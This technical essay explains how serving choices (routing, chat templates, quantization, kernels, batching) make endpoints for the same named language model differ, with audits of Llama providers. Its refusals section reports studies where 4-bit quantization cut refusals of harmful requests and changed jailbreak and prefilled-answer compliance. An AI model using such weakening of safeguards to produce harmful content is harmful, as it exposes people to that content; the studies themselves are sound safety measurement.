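# What counts as the same language model across quantization, kernels and serving choices

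## What happens between a model's name and its answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one fragment at a time. At each step it gives every possible next fragment a probability. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that its developer set by training. Most users do not run the model themselves. They send a request that names a model to a provider's network address, called an endpoint, and the provider runs the model on its own computers and returns the reply.

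Some models have open weights, meaning that the developer publishes them. Meta does this with its Llama models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them, and many companies compete to sell access to the same Llama model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models closed, and only they and a few cloud partners serve them. A customer who wants to check an endpoint for an open-weight model can download the weights, run the model and use its output as a reference to compare the endpoint against. If the weights are closed, the customer can only compare the endpoint with other endpoints for the same model or with its own earlier replies.

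The customer sees a model's name and its reply, but very little of what happens in between. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from their one-word answers, and found that 92 of 96 endpoints matched the model they claimed to serve. Of the other four, one served a substitute, one behaved like the right model with a different reasoning setting, and two remained unexplained. But the method picks the best match from a list of known models, so an endpoint can still match after its provider has altered the model considerably. Some of these alterations affect how the model behaves. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran identical weights on several serving programs and found that one model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on the program.

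### The path of a request

Suppose a customer asks a model named X whether it will rain in Oslo today, and includes a description of a weather service the model may call.

The provider's server first looks up the name. In vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, one setting gives the location of the weights and another gives the name or names the server responds to, and the two need not match. Large providers also put a router in front of many servers. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol, while chat-latest points to a model that OpenAI regularly replaces. At this step a provider can put different weights behind the name, either for every request or for a random share of them. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) analyse the second case in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

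Names also differ in how precisely they identify a model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, distinguish the checkpoint (one exact set of released weights) from the variant (such as a dated release or a version with extra reasoning) and the family that both belong to. Several of them work for a company that routes requests between providers, so they have a commercial interest in how providers differ. The distinction is still useful, because "we serve Llama" is a much weaker claim than "we serve this checkpoint".

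Next, the server turns the request into one string, the only kind of input the weights can process. It does this with a chat template, a rule that joins the provider's standing instructions, the description of the weather service and the customer's question, with markers between them. The template normally comes with the model, but the operator can supply a different one, which changes the text that the same weights receive.

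The tokenizer splits this string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 entries. At this stage, a provider can change the tokenizer version or shorten the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens in the prompt and reply combined. One vLLM option sets the window to whatever fits in the chip's memory, so two servers running the same weights on different chips can have different windows.

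The tokens then pass through the weights. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* splits this work into two phases. During prefill, the server processes the prompt's tokens together, and during decoding, it processes one new token at a time. It stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, called keys and values, in the KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. If a second request begins with the same text, the server can reuse the stored results for that beginning, a technique called prefix caching.

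A provider can quantize a model's weights, which means storing them with fewer bits. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) classes the quantized model as a derived artifact under the same nominal identity. The provider can also choose different kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, or process the request in a batch with other customers' requests. Some changes happen unless the operator specifies otherwise. For example, vLLM loads 32-bit weights in a 16-bit format by default.

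The pass ends with a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the logits enter the formula unchanged. A lower temperature moves probability towards the tokens with the highest logits. The formula has no value at T = 0, and servers read that setting as an instruction to take the token with the highest logit every time, which is greedy decoding. At other temperatures the server draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Many requests also set top-p, a limit on which tokens can take part in the draw: the server keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards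 the rest.

Customers often leave these settings out, and the provider's defaults then apply. vLLM takes its defaults from a file that the model's creator publishes with the weights, if there is one, but an operator can turn that off or override individual values. Two endpoints with the same weights can therefore sample from different probabilities for the same question when the request doesn't set a temperature.

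The server adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. The provider also sets this limit, which can matter more than anything else on this path. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The model solved 93.18 percent of them with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, but 0.08 percent with a limit of eight, because almost every answer broke off before the result. No provider would set a limit of eight tokens, but a limit that suits short answers can cut off long ones in the same way.

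Finally, the server turns the tokens back into text. In the Oslo case, that text is probably a call to the weather service, written in the notation the model learned in training. A parser must find the call and convert it into the structured format the customer's software expects. The operator of a vLLM server chooses the parser from a list or adds a new one. With the wrong parser, the call can arrive as ordinary text, and the customer's software never fetches the forecast, even though the weights produced a correct call.

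### Four standards of sameness

Given so many places where two deployments can differ, "the same model" can mean at least four things.

- Same files: the two deployments use identical weights and identical configuration, including the tokenizer, the chat template and the default settings.
- Same bits: identical input gives identical output, token for token. Where the server draws tokens at random, the random numbers count as part of the input.
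- Same distribution: for any prompt, the two deployments give every possible reply the same probability.
- Same task performance: the two deployments get equal scores on the tasks that matter to the user.

The third has the most exact statement in the literature. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) ask whether a reference P and an endpoint Q give each reply y to a prompt x the same probability, P(y | x) = Q(y | x). Cai and colleagues use the same equation to define an honest provider. Verma distinguishes exact replay, stable task results and stable overall statistics, and recommends that engineers decide which they need before running a test.

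Two servers can count as the same model by one standard and as different models by another. Suppose that only two tokens have any real chance of coming next, and that their logits are 2.00 and 1.98. At temperature 1, the first token has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.02)), or 0.505. A second server holds the same weights but uses a kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order, and the rounding raises the second logit to 2.01. The first token's probability falls to about 0.4975, which makes the second token slightly more likely.

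At temperature zero, the first server picks the first token and the second server picks the other one. Because each later token depends on the earlier ones, the two replies may share little wording after that. Yet the two servers' token probabilities are almost the same. An auditor who sampled at temperature 1 and counted how often the first token came up would need roughly 70,000 draws from each server to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level.

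The error in this example is slightly larger than usual. It changes the logarithm of the first token's probability by 0.015, whereas Pape and colleagues measured a typical drift below 0.01 between most serving programs and their reference. A smaller drift can still change which token is chosen when the top two are closer in probability, and a long reply offers many chances for this to happen. The change is harmless if the two tokens begin different phrasings of the same forecast, but if they are "yes" and "no", one of the servers has given the wrong answer about the rain.

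### Which standard implies which

Identical files guarantee none of the other three. The two servers above had the same weights and gave different bits. The best evidence on scores comes from Pape and colleagues, who ran five models on five serving programs and a reference program, at temperature zero, with the same 16-bit weights and prompts and one request at a time. On GSM8K, a small reasoning model (DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B) scored 78.47 percent on the reference program and 61.87 percent on Ollama, one of the serving programs. A larger model, Qwen3 30B, stayed within 0.09 points across all six programs on the same problems. Identical weights therefore often give nearly identical scores, but a buyer cannot count on it. The researchers attribute the gaps to numerical drift and to differences in the programs' default settings for processing logits. Anyone who counts those settings as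 configuration could say that the files, in the broad sense, were not identical.

If two deployments produce bit-identical outputs for every prompt and every set of random numbers, they have the same distribution and the same scores, but nobody can test every case. Auditors often compare replies at temperature zero instead, and Gao and colleagues object that this checks only the most probable token at each step. Two deployments can agree on that token while one gives it a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99, and customers who sample at a higher temperature will notice the difference. Matching outputs on any number of prompts also doesn't prove that the files are identical, because a slight change to the weights may leave all of those outputs unchanged. It is also hard to replay a run exactly. Verma lists what an engineer must record, including the chip, the driver version, the contents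 of the cache and the other requests in the batch, and even a complete record does not guarantee an exact replay.

If two servers have the same distribution of replies, their scores will be equal on average, because a score is an average over replies. Their outputs need not match bit for bit, since even two random draws from a single server differ. In practice, rounding rules out exactly equal distributions, so the useful question is how close they are. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) gives a method for calculating, from that closeness, a limit on how far any score of a given kind can differ. When a Llama model moved from its original software to vLLM, the limits stayed fairly narrow, within 5 percentage points on StrongREJECT, a test of how models handle harmful requests. When the model was also quantized, the limits became loose, so the method could not rule out a change in scores,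 though this does not show that one occurred. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of endpoints, converts an endpoint's distance from the developer's own endpoint into a fidelity score out of 100. It labels an endpoint faithful at 99.5 or above and "quantized or modified" below 95. Any such cut-off is a judgement about how much difference buyers should accept.

Equal scores are the weakest evidence that two setups behave the same. Verma ran three models on GSM8K at temperature zero with prefix caching on and off, using five sets of 200 problems. Between 34 and 47 percent of the answers had different wording, while average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Between 1.1 and 2.0 percent of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar or slightly larger share went from wrong to right. A company that cares about its overall success rate can ignore these changes, but one that has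 to reproduce a particular answer for an audit can't. Equal scores on mathematics are also weak evidence that a model's translations or refusals stay the same.

Providers' statements are mostly about model files. Anthropic tells customers that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster by reworking its serving software, and said the model and its weights were unchanged. Customers could not tell from that note whether the replies were still bit-for-bit identical or still came from the same distribution. In March OpenAI fixed a bug in the part of GPT-5.4 that processes images and kept the name, though it expected quality to improve for some uses. These statements leave unclear which of the four standards a provider claims to meet when it says that it serves model X.

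## Llama endpoints tested against Meta's own weights: quantization

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 endpoints of nine companies with the weights Meta had released. At the time, only two of the companies disclosed any optimization that changes a model's output distribution. Together.ai mentioned quantization, and Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching, which reuses a stored reply when a new request resembles an old one.

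Quantization was an obvious possible explanation because it saves so much memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, more than a single 80-gigabyte chip can hold. At 4 bits it needs a little over 35 gigabytes, but rounding the weights to fit in 4 bits changes the model.

### How quantization works

Take three weights: 0.62, −0.30 and 0.05. Four bits can distinguish sixteen values, and a common scheme uses fifteen of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The program first picks a scale s, so that the largest weight lands exactly on 7. Here s = 0.62/7, or about 0.0886. It then divides each weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number, which gives 7, −3 and 1. The file stores these small numbers and the scale. When the server needs the weights, it multiplies each number by the scale and gets 0.62, −0.27 and 0.09. In symbols, a weight w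 becomes

ŵ = s · round(w / s)

Quantization leaves the largest weight unchanged but increases the smallest by 77 percent. If the model multiplies each of the three weights by an input of 1 and adds the results, the sum rises from 0.37 to 0.44. A language model computes a huge number of such sums for every token, and many but not all of the errors cancel.

The whole numbers can also run from 0 to 15. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes this variant, in which the step is the largest weight minus the smallest, divided by 2^b − 1, where b is the number of bits. For the three weights above, the step would be 0.92/15, or 0.061. That is finer than 0.0886, but the file must also store an offset that marks where the range begins.

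Outliers make both schemes less accurate. If a fourth weight of 6.2 shared the same scale, s would rise to 0.886, and −0.30 and 0.05 would both round to zero. Quantization programs therefore divide the weights into blocks, often of 32, 64 or 128, and give each block its own scale. Smaller blocks reduce rounding error but take more space. A 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for every 64 weights add half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" file of this kind uses 4.5 bits per weight.

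The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest available value. Two popular alternatives, GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model and use the results to keep its outputs close to the original model's, even where that moves an individual weight further from its original value. A third, nf4, uses sixteen unevenly spaced values. All four methods produce 4-bit weights, but each produces different ones.

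A provider can also quantize the activations and the KV cache. Weights are fixed, so the provider rounds them once and stores the smaller file. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for each request. If the server rounds these too, the chip can do the multiplications in low precision, which saves computation as well as memory. Engineers write W4A16 for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 when both use 8 bits. The KV cache grows with the length of the conversation, so rounding it helps most with long prompts and long answers. A provider that rounds only the activations or the cache can truthfully say it serves the developer's weights, although its replies may follow a different distribution.

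### The test

Gao and colleagues' method needs only text. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the endpoint and to a reference copy of the model, and collects a set of replies from each. If both sets come from the same distribution, replies should be as similar across the two sets as they are within each set.

To measure resemblance, the researchers count the positions at which two replies have the same token. For replies y and y′ of up to L tokens,

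k(y, y′) = Σ_{i=1..L} 1{y_i = y′_i}

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call such a function a kernel, which has nothing to do with the kernels that run on a chip. This one is the Hamming kernel. For each prompt, the distance between the reference P and the endpoint Q is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′) | both from P] + E[k(y, y′) | both from Q] − 2 E[k(y, y′) | one from each]

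E stands for the average over random draws. Suppose every reply is either "yes" or "no", and the reference answers "yes" 90 percent of the time and the endpoint 60 percent. Two reference replies match with probability 0.82, two endpoint replies with probability 0.52, and one reply from each with probability 0.58. The MMD is then 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18, whereas it would be zero if the two distributions were equal.

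Two finite samples give a nonzero MMD even when they come from the same distribution. The researchers therefore drew both samples from the reference 1,000 times and recorded how large the MMD became by chance. In their simulations, they rejected the hypothesis that an endpoint matched the reference when chance alone would produce an MMD at least that large less than 5 percent of the time.

They first tried the test on changes they had made themselves, including 8-bit and 4-bit quantization and a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. The model continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages for up to 50 tokens each at temperature 1. With ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent, meaning it caught a typical change about three times in four.

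Detection rates varied widely around the median. The test detected 8-bit quantization in 79 percent of trials for Llama 3 8B but in only 8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, barely above its false-alarm rate. It detected the nf4 version of Google's Gemma 2 9B in 12 percent of trials. It also had little power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit weights, though few customers would mind, since 16-bit serving is normal practice.

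The Hamming kernel also ignores relationships between positions in a reply, because it compares replies one position at a time. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. Their MMD is zero, although they never give the same reply. The researchers also tried kernels without this flaw, but those needed far more samples to detect differences.

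### Eleven endpoints out of 31

For the audit, Gao and colleagues accepted both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights as legitimate references and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. They tightened the significance level to 1 percent, repeated each test on ten samples, and failed an endpoint if the test rejected it at least half the time. For the two 8B models, they added programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark and chat requests from the UltraChat dataset, with replies of up to 250 tokens. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

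Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. The table shows the failures by company and the share of HumanEval answers that Llama 3.1 8B got right. The last four rows show results for copies the researchers ran themselves.

| Who served the model | Endpoints that failed | HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4 of 4 | 52% |
| Perplexity | 4 of 4 | 6% |
| Groq | 2 of 4 | 26% |
| Fireworks | 1 of 4 | 68% |
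| Azure | 0 of 4 | 72% |
| Deepinfra | 0 of 4 | 64% |
| Together.ai | 0 of 4 | 66% |
| Replicate | 0 of 2 | no endpoint tested |
| Anyscale | 0 of 1 | no endpoint tested |
| 32-bit copy | – | 67% |
| 16-bit copy | – | 39% |
| 8-bit copy | – | 53% |
| 4-bit copy (nf4) | – | 0% |

Some of these verdicts were close enough that a different cut-off would have changed the count slightly. The test rejected Amazon's Llama 3 70B 58 percent of the time and Groq's Llama 3.1 70B 59 percent of the time, so both failed. Replicate's Llama 3 70B passed at 48 percent, although the test almost never rejected the researchers' own reference copies.

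A pass also doesn't rule out 8-bit quantization. Under the audit's stricter rules, the test never detected the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B and detected the 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B only 12 percent of the time. Together.ai, which had disclosed quantization, passed on all four models. The paper declares that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together.ai, and states that no provider learned of the work before its public release.

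On the Wikipedia prompts, the MMD between Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and Meta's weights was 0.03, the same as between Llama 3 8B and a different model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a substitute model would have been.

### What a failed test proves

A rejection is good evidence that the endpoint's replies follow a different distribution from the reference's, but it does not identify the cause. The researchers had not contacted the providers, so the paper contains no explanation from any of them. Perplexity's replies varied less than they should have. When asked to continue a bibliographic entry, the reference gave different made-up publishers and years, while Perplexity's endpoint kept returning the same publisher and 1988. The researchers suspected cached replies or a faulty temperature setting, either of which could happen with Meta's exact weights.

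The reference copy can also be set up incorrectly. The standard chat template for Llama 3.1 inserts the current date into the prompt. Gao and colleagues noticed from the providers' reported token counts that the endpoints did not do this, so they switched their own copies to the older Llama 3 template. Otherwise, they would have compared replies to two different prompts, and a faithful endpoint might have failed the test.

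A rejection also does not show that customers get worse answers. Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B failed the test but scored 68 percent on HumanEval, compared with 67 percent for the 32-bit reference. Groq's deployment also failed, but it scored only 26 percent. Across pairs of deployments, the MMD accounted for about 39 percent of the variation in the size of the accuracy gap, and the deployment with the altered distribution sometimes scored higher.

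The HumanEval scores are also somewhat suspect, because they rest on only 20 problems and the 16-bit copy scored 28 points below the 32-bit copy, a far larger loss than 16-bit storage normally causes. The 4-bit copy scored zero because it produced nonsense, often a word followed by a row of exclamation marks. But when Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) ran the same model in the same nf4 format on different serving software for *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, its average score rose by 0.6 points. A fault in the software or the conversion therefore probably caused the zero, rather than the normal effect of 4-bit quantization. This also means some of the test's successes against 4-bit models were easy.

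### What 8 and 4 bits cost

Later studies broadly agree that 8-bit formats reduce accuracy little on average, while the loss from 4-bit formats depends heavily on the model, method and task. Liu and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Eight-bit weights and activations preserved accuracy. Four-bit weights lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 1.4 points with the better of two methods, and 3-bit weights lowered it by at least 10.6. Accuracy fell up to four times as much on hard competition mathematics as on school problems.

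Quantization can also make a reasoning model write more. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) define an inflation ratio as the relative increase in the average number of reasoning tokens after quantization. A 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B made with AWQ averaged 73.2 percent across six reasoning benchmarks, against 72.5 for the original, and wrote 8 percent more reasoning tokens. Simple rounding to 4 bits raised the count by 42 percent, and one 3-bit method nearly quadrupled it. Customers who pay by the token pay for the extra reasoning, which can also cancel the gain in speed. On one benchmark the 4-bit model took 292 seconds and the original 285, although the 4-bit kernel generated tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

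Studies disagree on whether 4-bit quantization lengthens reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that quantized models that kept their accuracy did not give longer answers, and *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports lengths close to the original model's at 4 bits. The disagreement is fairly small. Lian and colleagues, who used at most 100 questions per benchmark, found that the 4-bit methods they tried, apart from simple rounding, lengthened reasoning by about 4 to 14 percent on average. All three studies found much longer reasoning under more aggressive quantization, especially in small models.

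Quantized models lose more accuracy on long prompts. Mekala and colleagues tested five Llama and Qwen models, partly on finding facts hidden in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Averaged across all their tasks, 8-bit formats lost less than one point, while 4-bit formats lost between 1.8 points (AWQ) and 6.9 (nf4). In one unusual case, nf4 lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score on a multilingual retrieval task by 59 points but raised that of the similarly sized Qwen2.5 72B by 0.6. Losses were generally larger in languages other than English. A provider that checked its 4-bit model only on short English questions could miss these losses.

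Quantization, like the prefix caching that Verma tested, can change many answers while barely changing average accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) uses the term "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), quantizing a model with 0.6 billion weights to 8 bits changed 5.0 percent of its answers but only moved its accuracy from 49.6 to 49.5 percent.

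Some answers also change without quantization. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) first measured these changes in two of Cloudflare's Clef models, which choose one option from a fixed list, for example to sort a bank customer's message into one of 77 categories. Restarting the server, switching serving software, changing the batch size or using another kernel altered between 0 and 0.92 percent of 2,400 decisions. Eight-bit quantization altered 0.88 to 2.12 percent, so its effect was sometimes no larger than that of these other changes. Four-bit quantization altered 3.50 to 5.79 percent, clearly more than any other source.

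On the full set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit copy of the larger Clef model gave only six fewer correct answers than the original. But 436 answers changed from correct to incorrect, and 430 changed from incorrect to correct.

### Refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and ordinary quality scores don't measure whether a quantized copy still does so. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality score held steady or rose. Seven of the nine were among the eleven 4-bit copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. Refusal rates changed by less than 3 points in the 8-bit copies and in those using Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format popular for running models on personal computers.

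That comparison measured quality with BERTScore, which rates how closely a reply resembles a reference text. The smallest Llama model, with about one billion weights, scored 8 points higher after 4-bit quantization. The model is unlikely to have improved that much, so BERTScore is probably a poor measure of quality here. The fall in refusals does not depend on BERTScore, and a second AI judge confirmed all nine cases.

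Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that quantization can also increase refusals. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8 percent of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's refusals, while the original complied with 45.0 percent. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B then produced harmful content more often than the original did, 24.2 percent of the time against 18.0 percent.

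To find out why, Kaya separated the size of the rounding error from its pattern. Errors of the same size in shuffled or random positions moved compliance up or down by a few points, but the changes averaged close to zero. Applying half the real error cut Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, roughly half the full effect, and reversing the error's sign reversed the direction of the change. Refusal therefore depended on which weights moved and in which direction. This helps explain why two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently. Kaya found no shift in either model with Q4_K_M.

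Kadadekar had reported that refusal rates fell by more than 20 points in AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama 3.2 3B. The two results need not conflict, because Kadadekar mostly used direct harmful requests while Kaya used jailbreaks, and the quantization methods also differed. The label "4-bit" is therefore a poor guide to a model's safety. Both studies cover only models with at most about 7 billion weights, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to the much larger models that commercial providers serve.

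### When the original is already quantized

Many leading open models are now released with quantized weights, unlike the originals discussed so far, which had 16-bit or 32-bit weights that another party later quantized. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's gpt-oss models store most of their weights in MXFP4, a format that uses 4.25 bits per weight. The larger model has 117 billion weights and fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. It is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. The experts hold more than 90 percent of the weights, so quantizing them alone provides most of the memory saving.

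The Chinese company Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with a trillion weights that it released in November 2025. The expert weights are 4-bit integers (INT4). Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks models, reported that the files take up about 594 gigabytes, compared with just over a terabyte for the earlier Kimi K2 Instruct, which has 8-bit weights. Moonshot AI acknowledges in *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* that quantization often hurts models that reason at length, so it used quantization-aware training, in which the model learns to work with rounded weights. The company reports all its benchmark results for the 4-bit version.

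*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes such training. The optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights, keeps a 32-bit master copy. Before each use, the software rounds the expert weights to 4 bits, so the model's predictions and errors come from the rounded weights. The optimizer then applies the corrections to the master copy as though no rounding had happened, because a rounding function has no useful slope to follow. Over many steps, the master copy settles on values that still work after rounding. DeepSeek released the DeepSeek-V4 models with 4-bit expert weights and mostly 8-bit weights elsewhere.

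For these models, "full precision" is a misleading name for the original. DeepSeek used a 32-bit master copy in training but published the rounded weights. A provider can unpack 4-bit weights into a 16-bit format, but this does not recover the values lost in rounding. In the example at the start of this section, 0.05 became 0.09, and writing 0.09 with more digits does not bring back 0.05. An auditor of Kimi K2 Thinking should use the INT4 release as the reference, and an "INT4" label on a marketplace endpoint for this model may refer to the original weights.

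Two 4-bit versions of a model can still have different weights. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 comes in MXFP4, with one scale for every 32 weights. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, a third-party version, converts the expert weights to INT4, with one scale for every 128, and also rounds the activations to 8 bits. MXFP4 can store only the sizes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, multiplied by the block's scale, whereas INT4 values are evenly spaced. If the largest weight in a block is 6, the INT4 scale from the earlier example is 6/7, and a weight of 1.5 becomes 1.71. NVIDIA (2026) also publishes a version of a DeepSeek-V4 model in its own 4-bit format, NVFP4.

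The publisher of the Kimi K3 conversion reports that it scored within two standard errors of the original on four benchmarks. This is some evidence that the two perform tasks equally well, but their files are different, and four average scores cannot rule out changed answers like those Blagojevich and Sunderland counted.

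## A thousand identical requests to one model: kernels, batching and speculative decoding

Quantization changes a model's weights, but replies can differ even when the weights stay the same. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, reported sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 235 billion weights. Each reply was 1,000 tokens long, and the temperature was zero, so the server should have picked the most probable token at every step. The model gave 80 distinct replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

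All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are correct. The other differences arose later. After the lab replaced some of the server's kernels with its own versions, all 1,000 replies were identical.

### Why the order of addition matters

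Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. If a format keeps three decimal digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 is 1,250, because the exact sum of 1,253.4 needs five. The error depends on which numbers the computer adds first. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic,

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change the last digit of 10^20, so it disappears. In the second line, the large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

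Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with so few digits that the next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first makes 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 then gives 1.0078. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds back to 1 again, so the total is 1.

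Rounding differences like these can reverse the order of two almost tied tokens. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the same model produced identical text on two hardware set-ups until it had to choose between "know" and "have". The first set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. The second gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so the replies diverged. The gap between the two logits was 0.125 on the first set-up and almost zero on the second. For values between 16 and 32, 0.125 is one step in bfloat16.

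### How other customers' requests change the order

Some operations on a graphics chip (GPU) add up results from parallel cores in whatever order the cores finish, but a language model normally uses none of these operations when it computes its logits. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result was identical to the last bit. The lab disagrees with the common explanation that this varying order makes identical requests produce different outputs, and quotes a version of it from Yuan and colleagues.

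The order of addition depends on the size of the batch. Suppose a kernel must add up one long row of numbers for each request. If the batch contains hundreds of requests, the kernel can give each row to one core, which adds it from start to finish. If the batch contains only a few, that would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each row across several cores and then combines their subtotals. The total is the same in exact arithmetic, but the rounding is different.

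The lab demonstrated this by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The inputs ranged from −1,000 to 1,000 and the running totals reached about a billion, so the relative error was tiny, but the results were not bitwise identical.

A server batches requests that arrive at about the same time, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is. If exactly the same requests arrived again in the same way, the server would give the same replies. But a customer cannot see or control the other requests, so the replies seem to vary at random.

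Results from Pape and colleagues fit this account. They ran each test twelve times with one request at a time. SGLang, Ollama and their reference program each got the same GSM8K score every time, while vLLM and LMDeploy varied by about a tenth of a point on some models. They traced one source of variation in LMDeploy to its kernel, which chose whichever token a core delivered first when two had identical logits. Parallel timing can therefore still affect a reply, though in this case it affected the choice of token and not the computation of the logits.

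Batch size can also affect a reply indirectly. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that serving programs keep several kernels for the same job and choose one based on the number of tokens in the batch. The prefix cache has a similar effect. If a server processes 100 tokens in the prefill phase and then generates 50, it groups the additions differently than if it had processed all 150 at once.

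### What a batch-invariant server must fix

A kernel is batch-invariant if it adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab identified three operations in a language model that need care to make batch-invariant because they add up many numbers.

Normalization rescales each token's numbers to a standard size, which requires summing their squares. The simplest fix is to compute each token's sum on a single core, even if other cores are idle. This wastes capacity in small batches, but those finish quickly anyway.

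Matrix multiplication is harder, because GPUs have instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers, and each instruction may add in a different order. Standard libraries switch between instructions and block sizes to suit the batch. The lab compiled one configuration and used it for every batch size, and its kernel was about 20 percent slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

In attention, the model combines the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, so the sum runs over the length of the conversation. In the lab's fix, the server first writes the new keys and values into the KV cache, so that the kernel reads new and old ones in the same layout. The kernel then cuts the conversation into pieces of a fixed size. An ordinary kernel varies the number of pieces to keep the cores busy, so it might cut 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and into fewer on a busy one. The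 batch-invariant kernel always cuts them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

The lab timed 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel brought that down to 42. The lab had made little effort to optimize the code.

### How far the noise moves benchmark scores

Differences in wording are very common, but changes in the final answer are much rarer. Verma changed only the attention kernels inside one serving program, and the text changed on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. Xin and colleagues ran the 1,319 GSM8K problems through ordinary SGLang at three levels of load, from eight requests at a time to all of them at once. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, while accuracy stayed between 93.71 and 94.01 percent. With Llama 3.1 70B, the wording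 changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16.

Other reruns gave similar results. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) repeated a test of four models on 6,596 rephrased GSM8K problems with identical settings. Between 1.2 and 2.3 percent of the outcomes changed, with about as many going from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

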